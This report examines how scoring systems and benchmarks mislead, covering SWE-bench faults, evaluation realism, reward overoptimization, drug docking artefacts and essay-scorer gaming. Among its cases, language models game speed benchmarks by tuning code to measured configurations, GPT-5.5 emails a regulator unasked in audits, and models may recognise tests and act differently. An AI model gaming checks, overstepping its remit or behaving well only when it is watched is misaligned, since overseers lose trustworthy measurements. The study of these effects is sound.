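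The problem is worse when a program writes both the question and the reference answer. Huang and colleagues point out that an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer can be mistaken for a failure of the model. Since their search builds on past failures, it could keep returning to a subject where the reference answers are wrong. They reduce this risk by using only questions with verifiable answers, but a question about the quality of an essay has no verifiable answer.

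### Faulty tests of programming ability

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have often used to compare their models. Each problem comes from an open-source project. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests from the project, which serve as the reference, then determine whether the change is correct. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

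OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, limited to 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One problem required a function with the exact name "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. The tests for one mathematical function covered three bugs, although the description mentioned only one.

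About 82 of the 138 reviewed problems (59.4 per cent) are faulty, which is 16 per cent of the full 500. The review covered only problems that a model often failed, so its rate of faults can't be applied to the whole set. The share of faulty problems in the full set is at least 16 per cent, but nobody can tell from this review how much higher it is.

A search for failures will miss a wrong reference if the model passes the faulty test. OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and linked it to a particular release of the software. The model had presumably learned this in training.

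OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the full set), while a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). The engineers reported overly lenient tests more than twice as often as the agents did. Such tests let incomplete solutions pass, so correcting them would lower a model's score.

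OpenAI's models take these tests, so the company benefits when a failure is traced to the test. But it published examples from the first audit that anyone can check, and it had to retract its own advice after the second. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

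Image classifiers had reached a similar point a few years earlier. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a leading classifier made on a carefully labelled part of ImageNet. They judged that in 298 cases (44 per cent) the classifier was right, the answer was unclear, or the original label was wrong or problematic. The title refers to an unbaked bagel that ImageNet labelled "dough" and a classifier labelled "bagel".

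The reference was weakest on new kinds of answer. Earlier experts had listed the acceptable labels for each picture by reviewing the answers of 70 older classifiers, so they had never considered an answer that none of the 70 gave. The new classifier gave 221 such answers, which were all counted as mistakes at first. The reviewers accepted 140 of them (63 per cent). An auditor who searches for unusual behaviour will probably face the same difficulty, since a reference rarely covers cases its makers had not thought of.

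Many of the failures were real, however. Of the 378 mistakes that remained, the reviewers classed about 41 per cent as major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understood the classes. In one of these, the classifier called a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

### Judging the cases again

The simplest way to tell whether the scoring system or the original judges were wrong is to have other people judge the suspected failures again. The new judges' random errors are unrelated to the errors that helped select the cases. In the earlier example, where teachers' errors contributed 0.2 of an apparent overestimate of 1.0, a second panel would find an overestimate of 0.8 on average.

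This works best if the judges don't know what the grader or the first panel decided. The reviewers of the ImageNet mistakes could see both the classifier's answer and the existing label, which may have influenced them. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro formed an opinion before they saw the automatic analysis, which is better, but they received only problems that the filter had flagged. People who know they are looking at suspected faults may find faults in almost anything.

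An auditor can guard against this by mixing in randomly drawn cases. Suppose the auditor takes 100 suspected failures and 100 random essays that the grader has scored, removes all marks and names, and shuffles them. A new panel of teachers marks all 200 and differs from the grader by more than a point on 60 of the suspected failures and 5 of the random essays. Failures are rare among random essays, so the 5 are probably the panel's mistakes. If the panel is wrong equally often about suspected essays that the grader marked correctly, about 2 of the 60 are also mistakes and the other 58 are real failures. If the panel had disagreed with the grader on 40 of the random essays, the same calculation would give only about 33 real failures.

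The calculation overstates the auditor's case if the suspected failures are harder to mark than ordinary essays. In that case it would help to add a second set of comparison essays that resemble the suspected failures in topic, length and style, but on which the grader and the first panel agreed.

The random cases also correct the bias from reviewing only disagreements. When Vasudevan and colleagues corrected the labels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 96.3 to 97.9 per cent. It could hardly have fallen, since they re-examined only answers that counted as wrong. Some answers that counted as right may have been mistakes too, but finding them would have required checking a sample of those answers.

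Blind judges may overlook evidence that they would have looked for if they had seen the program's answer. One classifier answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found the same model of car and style of number plate. They would probably never have checked without knowing the classifier's answer. A reasonable compromise is to record a blind judgement first, then show the judges both answers in random order without saying which came from the program. The judges can discuss any remaining disagreements, as the ImageNet reviewers did.

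Some disputes will remain because the parties disagree about the standard, not the case. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often the program wrongly predicted reoffending, and concluded that it discriminated against black defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for every racial group, which is a different definition of fairness. Both sides relied on the same data, so new judges could not have settled the dispute without first agreeing on a definition. An auditor should therefore write down what counts as a failure before the search begins.

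### Inputs that look like tests

Even a failure that is clearly the program's fault may be misleading if the program would behave differently in ordinary use. Cen and Alur argue that people can change their behaviour when they know about an audit, whereas an AI system's answers to an auditor's queries are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. This is a fair assumption for a simple essay grader, which gives an essay the same mark whoever submits it, but it fails if the maker designed the program to recognise tests. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during official tests, as an example of a company manipulating a test. Large language models may also recognise tests without being designed to.

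*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how realistic such tests are. It used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model plays the user of the model being tested and invents the results of that model's actions, such as the contents of a file it opens. A second copy of the tested model then read two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and chose the more realistic one. It chose the audit at most 14 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if it could not tell them apart.

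To make each message more realistic, the researchers had the auditing model write four versions of it. A copy of the tested model criticised each version, the auditing model revised it twice, and the copy chose the result that looked most like real use.

| Tested model | Audit judged more realistic, ordinary method | Audit judged more realistic, revised messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
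| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The realistic audits found different failures from the ordinary ones. In ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 often faced an openly harmful request and refused it. It was more likely to go along with harm that was part of routine work for a plausible employer or that built up gradually. GPT-5.5, by contrast, sometimes took drastic steps in ordinary audits that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, after it had found evidence of wrongdoing and had no person to turn to. The realistic audits rarely created that situation, and the model raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Unrealistic tests can therefore miss failures that users would encounter and produce failures that they would not.

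The researchers spent a similar amount of computation on much longer audits, which let the auditing model go back and try other approaches. They then kept the attempt with the most worrying behaviour. The attempts they kept were more worrying than the revised audits but far less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely try to cheat on such tests, so the longer search is still the better way to bring out as much bad behaviour as possible. Realism would matter more if models started to behave well only when they recognised a test.

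These results depend heavily on language models as judges. The researchers checked only one of their measures against human judgements, on 65 transcripts, and it was not the one in the table. A model that can pick out the audit when asked may not do so unprompted during the test. The revised audits also strayed further from the behaviour the researchers wanted to test, especially with GPT-5.5. A copy of the tested model helps to design the audit and could in principle steer it away from the model's weaknesses, although the researchers saw no sign of this.

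An auditor of the essay grader could use a similar measure with human judges. After the blind marking, the teachers would receive pairs of essays, one written for the audit and one by a pupil, and guess which was the pupil's. If they were right about half the time, the audit essays would pass for real ones, but pupils might still hardly ever write essays of that kind. Zhou and colleagues note that when an auditor invents the cases, a failure may belong to a group smaller than the minimum share, even if the test has reached its threshold. To find out how common the failure is, the auditor would have to look for similar essays among those that pupils submit.

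## Experiments in which selection by score produces failures

Tutors, editors and optimisation programs choose cases that score well, whereas a search audit looks for cases that are wrong. An experiment can test whether choosing by score is enough to produce failures. The researcher has a selector choose by score, without asking it to look for errors, and then measures the chosen case with an instrument the selector had no access to.

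### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to the same request, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. A larger n means stricter selection. Researchers usually measure strictness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which describes how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers. For each selected answer, take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after selection to its probability before; the divergence is the average of these logarithms.

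To calculate it, replace each score with its rank u, the share of all possible answers that score lower. Before selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has rank u with density n × u^(n−1), so the divergence is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u among the winners. That average is −1/n, which gives

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula holds for any language model and any reward model, as long as no two answers tie. The divergence grows slowly, from 1.4 at n = 10 to 8.2 at n = 10,000.

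*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used this measure to study how selection affects quality. Asking people to judge so many answers would have been expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, selected answers with a small model and measured the winners with the large one. As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, the large model's score closely followed

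true reward = d × (α − β × d),

where the average unselected answer counts as zero, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Suppose a reward model's peak comes at n = 100. The formula then gives these values:

| Answers per request | Divergence | True reward, as a share of its peak |
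|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 5 million | 14.4 | about 0% |

Independent, normally distributed errors would not cause such a fall, so the fall suggests that the errors are heavy-tailed or depend on quality. The curve alone cannot show what the bad winners have in common.

The reference was itself a reward model, so the experiment could not detect a fault that it shared with the reward models it checked. Tasks that can be checked with a clock and exact arithmetic avoid this problem. These reward models also date from 2022, and selection has changed since then. In best-of-n, the model that writes the answers sees no scores, but many systems now give it the score and let it revise its work.

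### Programs that are fast only when measured

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied this newer kind of selection. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up programs for an Apple computer's graphics processor. Ten tasks came from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography, and each started from a working program.

In each round, a model received the task description, the current program and its latest results, and proposed a revision. The test software ran the revision on three configurations, such as three sizes of input, and divided the speed on each by the hardware's maximum. The score was the geometric mean of the three fractions, or zero if any output was wrong. The revision replaced the current program only if its score was higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program once on a fourth configuration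 that had been held out of every round. It might have a new input size, a new parameter or a different mix of data. The task descriptions required programs that worked for any parameters, and the models received no instruction to exploit the test.

The models completed 65 searches, and 53 of these ended in a win, meaning a program at least 5 per cent faster than the original on the measured configurations. The gain carried over to the held-out configuration in 37 of the wins, but not in the other 16 (30 per cent). Of those 16 programs, two produced wrong output there, four ran at about the original speed, and ten were slower. Eight of the ten were only 3 to 12 per cent slower, while the other two ran at about a third and a quarter of the original speed.

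Gallego assigned a cause to each of the 16. The speeds in this table are multiples of the original program's speed.

| Cause | Programs | Example | Measured speed | Held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the measured configurations | 9 | Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| Wrong on a configuration that the loop never ran | 2 | Table lookup proof, Gemini | 36.5 | Wrong output |
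| Strategy that suits only the measured data | 3 | Sorting into buckets, Gemini | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The clearest example of tuning comes from sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs that multiplies d tables of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. In all three measured configurations, d was 2. In the fourth round, Opus added a branch that used specially written code when d was 2 and general code otherwise. In its reply, Opus described the special code as "the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)". The final program ran at 8.14 times the original speed on the measured configurations, but at 0.90 times the original speed on the held-out configuration, which had a d of 3 and a different number system.

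Tuning does not always leave a branch in the program that a reader could point to. In another cryptographic task, Opus rewrote a shared routine to use small lookup tables. The measured configurations used the routine three times in each thread, and their speed doubled. The held-out configuration used it 15 times, which exhausted the processor's fastest memory and cut the speed to 0.34 of the original.

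In the bucket task, the measured data spread evenly over the buckets, while the held-out data sent about 38 per cent of the items to one bucket. Gemini's strategy for dividing the work suited only an even spread. Opus also lost most of its gain, falling from 8.36 to 1.18, but still counts as a success because the threshold is 1.05. The 30 per cent figure therefore leaves out some large losses, and it includes two programs that had nothing wrong with them. In the wave simulation, for example, the original already ran at 97 per cent of the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration, so little improvement was possible.

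### Chance, habit and selection

Gallego repeated three of the Opus searches once each. In the sumcheck task, the new winner was 5.3 times as fast as the original on the measured configuration and 0.89 times as fast on the held-out one, almost the same slowdown as before. But this program had no branch for d = 2. Instead, Opus had sped up multiplication only in the measured number system. The held-out configuration changed both d and the number system, so its result alone could not show which change caused the gap. Tests that varied them separately showed that the number system caused it. A held-out check that changes one thing at a time is easier to interpret but takes more runs to cover the same changes.

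In the task with the shared routine, none of the ten new proposals beat the original program, so there was no winning program to check. The third search again produced a program that worked equally well on the held-out configuration. Chance therefore partly determines which failures appear.

Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone produces the gaming. This is plausible, but the models' habits may also contribute. Programmers often write special code for the cases they expect, and the models had information about which cases the test would measure. GPT-5.5's explanation of one of its branches includes the words "since the benchmark sizes are already known". To separate the two causes, an experimenter could pick programs at random from the same proposals and measure how often they fail on the held-out configuration. If they failed as often as the selected programs, selection would not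 be the cause.

The loop clearly contributed in at least one case. In a simulation of magnets, a revision by Opus was slower than the original on the two larger measured grids and faster on the smallest. The loop kept it because the gain on the smallest grid outweighed the two losses in the geometric mean. The program was 6 per cent slower on the held-out grid, which was of medium size.

### When the held-out configuration leaks

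A held-out check works only if its contents are hidden from the selection process. Three of the twelve cryptographic task descriptions mistakenly named the held-out configuration, and four winning programs included a branch for it. Gemini's program for one hashing task had a fast path for exactly the message length and settings of the final test, where it ran 15.7 times as fast as the original. The 37 successes include these four programs, even though their check was no longer held out.

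To test the leak's effect, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the leaked details removed. With the leak, four of the nine winners had a special branch for the held-out configuration, and all four branches disappeared when the details were removed. A different program, by GPT-5.5, included the held-out case of a hashing task without having seen it, because that case's digest length of 32 bytes is a public standard. That program was tuned equally well for every length and ran about 21 times as fast as the original on the final test.

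The difference between four branches and one is small, but the content of the branches makes the result more convincing, because the less obvious held-out constants appeared only when the description had named them. The effect on speed is less clear. Seven of nine programs passed the held-out check with the leak, and eight of nine passed without it. In one cryptographic task, GPT-5.5's held-out speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when the leak was removed, which Gallego takes as evidence that the leak had hidden a failure. But on the same task, Gemini's speed rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from wrong output to a speed of 2.29. Each condition had only one search, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

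### How far feedback can inflate a score

Gallego also gives a mathematical account of how much a selector can raise a score without improving anything. Suppose a test uses N configurations drawn at random, and the selector receives k bits of feedback about them, where one bit is a single yes-or-no answer such as "the new version scored higher". Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. With probability at least 1 − β, the winner's average score over all configurations is then no more than r below its measured score, where

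r = B × √(((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

The proof lists in advance every program the selector could try. Each yes-or-no answer splits the selector's path in two, so k answers lead to at most 2^(k+1) programs. Because the list is fixed before the configurations are drawn, each program's measured score is an ordinary sample average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a given program's average is too high by more than r, and adding up these probabilities for the whole list gives the bound. The allowance for error scales roughly as √(k/N), so keeping it the same with four times as many answers requires four times as many test cases.

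Suppose a developer revises an essay grader ten times and learns each time only whether the new version is more accurate on the same set of marked essays. The developer needs about 530 essays to be 95 per cent sure that the measured accuracy is at most 10 percentage points too high. Gallego's loop had three configurations per task. With that few, the formula gives a bound, r, of 1.33 times the whole range of scores, even if the loop returns only one bit per round. The loop actually returned exact speeds, about 1,920 bits over ten rounds, so r was 14.9 times the range. A bound larger than the range doesn't limit the possible error, so only the held-out check could show whether the gains were real.

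A second theorem shows that a selector can achieve inflation at this rate. In its example, the configurations fall into m equally likely groups, arranged in pairs, and a program can recognise the group it is running on. For each pair, the selector submits a program that does well on the first group and equally badly on the second. By checking whether this program beats a neutral one, the selector learns which group is more common in the test. After m/2 comparisons, the selector builds a program that does well on the more common group of every pair. Its true average is unchanged, but its measured score rises on average by at least (σ/8) × √(m/N), where σ is the amount a program can gain or lose on each group.

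With 48 test cases, 12 groups and the largest possible σ, the theorem guarantees a rise of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In simulations, the rise was about 14 points after only six yes-or-no answers.

The theorem shows that some selector can inflate a score in this way, not that every selector will, so Gallego overstates the theorem by calling it a proof that gaming is inevitable. It also doesn't predict the 30 per cent in the experiment, which used a fixed set of three configurations and not a random sample.

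### Designing a held-out check

The theory is most useful for choosing held-out cases. If a program can single out at most L configurations by name, and no configuration has a probability above μ, its score can be inflated by at most 2σL × √(μ/N) on average. This bound is tiny when there are very many equally likely configurations. For one task, Gallego compares two possible held-out checks. The first changes a number that cryptographic standards fix at one of a few values, so a program could include a branch for each value. The second draws the input size from about 100,000 possibilities, so a program has little chance of naming the right one.

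The experiment supports this advice. Two of GPT-5.5's winners had special code for grids whose width was a power of two, and the final test caught them because it used widths of 192 and 1,536. But an unpredictable configuration does not help when a program's strategy depends on a general property of the data, as in the bucket task. In that case, the final test has to change that property.

Gallego's other rules follow from individual failures. Designers should check that the task description does not reveal the final test. They should measure the quantity that matters as well as correctness, because eight of the nine tuned programs gave correct output on the held-out configuration but were slower than the original. Gallego recommends a simple text search as a quick first filter for branches that test for particular parameter values. The search cannot find the overloaded routine or the incorrect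 constant in one of the two incorrect programs, which was off by 5 parts in about 8.6 billion.

Gallego also advises designers not to rely on written prohibitions. The sumcheck description forbade fixed configuration values in the code, and Opus's program complied by reading d at run time and branching on it. But one evaded rule does not show that prohibitions never work, and the experiment did not compare searches with and without them.

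The last rule is to report a cause for each failure as well as a rate, but the causes are partly a matter of judgement. Claude Fable 5, an AI model, graded the programs using a written scheme and had to cite specific code for each grade. A second AI grader, which did not see the first grades, agreed on 15 of 21 programs. The two graders agreed on 18 of those 21 when the question was simply whether a program was gamed or harmless.

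The study is a preprint by a single author, who also designed the tasks. It used one type of computer and, apart from the repeats, ran one search for each model and task. Even if the 53 wins were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate would run from about 20 to 44 per cent. The wins are not independent, because the models worked on the same tasks. Each task also had only one held-out configuration, so some of the 37 successes might have failed on another.

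### Drug candidates that exploit the score

Selection happens on a much larger scale in early drug discovery. A docking program fits a computer model of a molecule into a pocket on a protein and estimates how tightly the two would bind. Chemists then make the most promising molecules and test them in the lab. Between 2016 and 2023, the number of molecules that suppliers had in stock or could make to order grew from 3.5 million to over 29 billion, but a research group can still afford to test only a few hundred.

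Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, examined how this growth affects the top-scoring molecules. They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, then drew random subsets of different sizes from the results. Each tenfold increase in the number of molecules improved the scores of the top 5,000 by a roughly constant amount. The single best score improved faster.

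The researchers inspected these top molecules and found artefacts, which are molecules that scored well because of a specific flaw in the program or its input. Of the 1.3 billion molecules scored for the sigma-2 receptor, more than 98 of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Below the top 100,000, artefacts almost disappeared. For a dopamine receptor, the main fault was that the program favoured molecules bent into strained shapes.

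Lyu and colleagues use simple arithmetic to explain why artefacts fill the top ranks as a library grows. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact and all artefacts score higher than any genuine candidate. A library of a million molecules would contain 10 artefacts, a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion would contain 10,000, so all of the top 100 would be artefacts. The docking program has the same error rate in both cases, and a random audit of a few thousand molecules would probably find no artefacts in either library.

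The researchers distinguish artefacts from molecules that the program overrates by an ordinary margin of error. Ordinary overestimates are spread through the upper ranks, while artefacts are concentrated at the very top. The flaws that produce artefacts are hard to correct because artefacts are too rare to appear in the usual tests before a large search, and the flaws differ from one protein to the next.

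A more general remedy is to pick candidates from a wide range of ranks. Lyu and colleagues simulated a chemist who picks 20 molecules from each of five bands: the top 100, ranks 101 to 1,000, and so on down to rank 1,000,000. In the example with 10,000 artefacts, the first three bands contain only artefacts and the last two contain none, so 40 of the 100 picks would be genuine candidates instead of zero. In the simulations for larger libraries, spreading the picks reduced the share of artefacts from 100 per cent to between 25 and 50 per cent. Spreading the picks sacrifices few binders if molecules further down are almost as likely to bind. Laboratory tests on two of the proteins suggested that they are, since the share of molecules that bound levelled off above a certain score. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that spreading the picks does not address ordinary overestimates.

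More recent laboratory results suggest that larger libraries are still worth searching. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, compared three searches for molecules that block AmpC, an enzyme that bacteria use to resist antibiotics. Of the molecules tested from a library of 99 million, 2 per cent worked. The share was 25 per cent for a library of 1.7 billion and 37 per cent for one of 13.2 billion. The researchers say their growing experience with this enzyme may explain some of the improvement.

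The researchers also did not rely on the very highest scores. In their experience, artefacts begin to appear above the top one in a million, and a cut-off of about one in 100,000 gives the best results. For the largest AmpC search they used the top one in 250,000, which left about 50,000 molecules to choose from. They selected 303 of these, and 241 were successfully made and tested. A group searching a library this large can reject the most suspicious scores and still have far more candidates than it can test.

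A program that designs new molecules can exploit a docking score more directly than one that searches a list. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a review of such programs, notes that scores from one widely used docking program rise with molecule size, so a design program can improve them by adding atoms. The review recommends comparing the results with both random molecules and known ones, taking size into account. Most studies of these programs stop at computer tests, so there is little laboratory evidence of how often their high scores are wrong.

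### Checking with a second scorer

Another way to catch artefacts is to score the top-scoring molecules again with a program that works differently. A molecule that scored well because of a flaw in the first program should get an ordinary score from the second, unless both have the same flaw. *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations* recommends this as normal practice.

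Suppose a shortlist contains 10,000 artefacts and 10,000 genuine candidates, and the second program accepts 1 per cent of the artefacts and half of the genuine candidates. The new shortlist has 100 artefacts and 5,000 genuine candidates, so the share of artefacts falls from 50 to 2 per cent. If half of the artefacts instead exploit a flaw that both programs share, about 5,050 artefacts will pass and their share will stay at about 50 per cent. A second program therefore helps much more when its errors differ from those of the first.

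*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested two such methods. One estimates the effect of the surrounding water on binding, and the other calculates the binding energy in more detail. In data from earlier searches against nine proteins, rescoring lowered the ranks of high-ranking molecules that did not bind and left the true binders relatively unaffected. Researchers working with old data already know the answers and may adjust the method to fit them, so the study also used rescoring to filter new AmpC candidates and tested the filter in the laboratory. In such a test, chemists have to make some of the molecules that the filter rejects, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it also rejects molecules that bind.

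A newer or more complex program is not necessarily a better second scorer. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* examined programs that predict the joint structure of a protein and a molecule. It used 1,293 molecules that had ranked highly in docking against AmpC, 247 of which laboratory tests had confirmed as inhibitors. Given one inhibitor and one false hit picked at random, docking gave the inhibitor the better score 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 68.1 per cent for Boltz-2, 60.5 per cent for AlphaFold 3 and 50 per cent for guessing. An earlier version of the study, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, reports that for the dopamine receptor, docking and Boltz-2 both reached about 71 per cent, while AlphaFold 3 hardly separated true hits from false ones.

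These comparisons cover all kinds of false hits, most of which may be ordinary overestimates. A program that is worse overall could still be good at recognising artefacts if its flaws differ from the first program's. But it would be unwise to replace the first score with the second, or to reject a molecule just because the two disagree.

A second score also stops being independent once the selector uses it. If a chemist searches billions of molecules for those that do well on both programs, the top scorers will include any that exploit a flaw in each. Such molecules will be much rarer than artefacts of a single program, but a search of a larger library or a program that designs molecules could still find them. Gallego's final test would lose its independence in the same way if its results went back to the language models after every search. A laboratory test of the final candidates would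 still provide an independent check for the chemist, and a fresh configuration would provide one in Gallego's experiment.

### Separating gaming, overfitting and noise

When a winner does worse on the independent check, there are at least three possible explanations. One is noise, meaning the measured score was high by chance and would fall if someone repeated the measurement. Another is overfitting, meaning the winner treats all cases alike, but in a way that suits only the measured ones. A third is gaming, meaning the winner gives the measured cases special treatment or exploits a flaw in the scoring program, whether or not anyone intended it. The three designs differ in how well they can distinguish these explanations.

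| | Best-of-n answers | Graphics programs | Docked molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check | A larger reward model | A new configuration | Inspection and laboratory tests |
| Evidence of noise | True reward rises, but more slowly than the score | The speed changes when the timing is repeated | False hits are spread through the upper ranks |
| Evidence of overfitting | Hard to separate from gaming | The gain depends on the type of data, without special code | Hard to separate from gaming |
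| Evidence of gaming | True reward falls as selection tightens | Special code or tuning for the measured cases | False hits crowd the top and share a fault |

Gallego's design is the best at separating the three, because anyone can repeat the timing and read the program. Each speed was the median of three repetitions, each based on ten timed runs. When Gallego repeated the whole measurement eight times for four of the original programs, three of the scores varied by less than 1 per cent, so a gain of 5 per cent on those tasks was well outside the noise. The fourth varied by about 10 per cent, so a small gain on that task could easily be due to chance variation in the timing. The distinction between overfitting and gaming was less clear, and the two AI graders disagreed about how to classify the overloaded routine.

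The best-of-n curve is only an average over many answers. It can show that noise is not the whole explanation, but someone would have to read the winning answers to find out whether they were, for instance, all unusually long. In docking, a molecule cannot adapt to the test, so the useful distinction is between a specific flaw and general imprecision. A chemist can correct a specific flaw or avoid the ranks where it dominates, but general imprecision requires a better scoring method or more laboratory tests.

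A school could combine these methods to check an essay grader. It could first test a tutor's template on new questions, with a new panel of teachers, to see whether luck explains the template's high score. If the grader still overrates the essays, the school can remove one feature of the template at a time, such as the repeated question or the long words, until the overestimate disappears.

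## Essay scorers tested by people trying to mislead them

A school could also invite people to mislead the grader. In a challenge study, the organisers explain how a scoring system works, ask participants to produce cases that it will score wrongly, and compare its scores with reference scores. A person can write only a few essays, far fewer than the thousands of cases a machine search can try, but may think of tricks that nobody would have built into the search.

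### The e-rater challenge

Around 2000, Educational Testing Service (ETS) was considering whether to use its essay-scoring program, e-rater, alongside human markers on the GRE, its American test for applicants to postgraduate courses. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) reported a test in which people tried to mislead the program, in *Stumping E-Rater*. They later summarised it in a chapter of the same name in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, a collection of ETS research (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014).

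The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS assessment specialists. They received a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for. The researchers gave each writer two essay questions and asked for two essays on each, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. They also asked the writers to explain why e-rater would misjudge each essay. The writers submitted 63 of a possible 108 essays.

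Two trained readers marked the essays on the usual GRE scale of 1 to 6, with 0 for off-topic essays. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer intended. The researchers compared e-rater's score with the average of the two readers' scores. The table covers 54 essays and leaves out nine that came without a prediction.

| | Meant to be overrated | Meant to be underrated |
|---|---|---|
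| Essays | 30 | 24 |
| Wrong in the intended direction | 26 (87%) | 10 (42%) |
| – by half a point | 6 | 4 |
| – by 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| – by 2 points or more | 8 | 3 |

The half-point differences mean little, since the readers agreed on the score for only 52 per cent of the essays. Excluding those differences, the writers got the program to score 20 of the 30 essays higher than the readers did, and 6 of the other 24 lower. It is probably easier to give a bad essay the features that a program scores highly than to write a good essay without them.

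A companion study in the same collection tested e-rater on essays by about 1,700 prospective students who were not trying to mislead it. E-rater came within a point of a human reader on 93 per cent of those essays, compared with about 65 per cent of the challenge essays. Two human readers agreed within a point on 99 per cent of the students' essays and 92 per cent of the challenge essays. The challenge essays were therefore somewhat harder for people to mark, but this explains only a small part of the drop in e-rater's agreement with human readers.

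The largest overestimates went to essays that repeated themselves. Some writers repeated the same set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph but reworded its first sentence, replaced a few key words and reordered the remaining sentences. Essays that rambled, missed the point or used faulty logic also received undeservedly high marks if they contained relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

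ETS later added filters to e-rater. One flags essays that share very few words with the question, and another flags essays that repeat the same substantive words too often. According to Powers and colleagues, essays flagged for repetition go to human markers and receive no e-rater score. These filters catch the crudest tricks, but a rambling essay with the right vocabulary can pass both.

### Nonsense essays and a detector

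Les Perelman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, automated the writing of essays that mislead scorers. His BABEL generator takes a few keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long, rare words. One essay, about snow and holidays, contains the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Perelman argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that scoring programs measure numerical stand-ins for good writing, and that students could get a high score by inserting these into any paper, however incoherent.

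ETS's reply confirmed the failure on a large scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated at least 1,000 BABEL essays for each of 100 questions from the GRE and two other kinds of test. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5, and none triggered a warning. A 2016 version, which added a measure of coherence among other changes, lowered many of the scores to 3, still much higher than the essays deserved.

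E-rater scores an essay with a weighted sum of its measured features. The BABEL essays' vocabulary values did not overlap with those of real essays. A weighted sum cannot flag such values as suspicious, so it adds more credit for sophisticated words, which is an example of extremal Goodhart.

The same extreme values made the BABEL essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's own features, using about 165,000 essays, and tested it on another 41,260. It separated BABEL essays from real ones without error. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, and it flagged 90 across the five writing tasks, or about one in 4,800. The paper's abstract gives the number as 76, which is the count for only one task. Human markers had given 89 of the 90 either the lowest mark or no valid mark, so sending flagged essays to a second person would add little work and harm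 hardly anyone.

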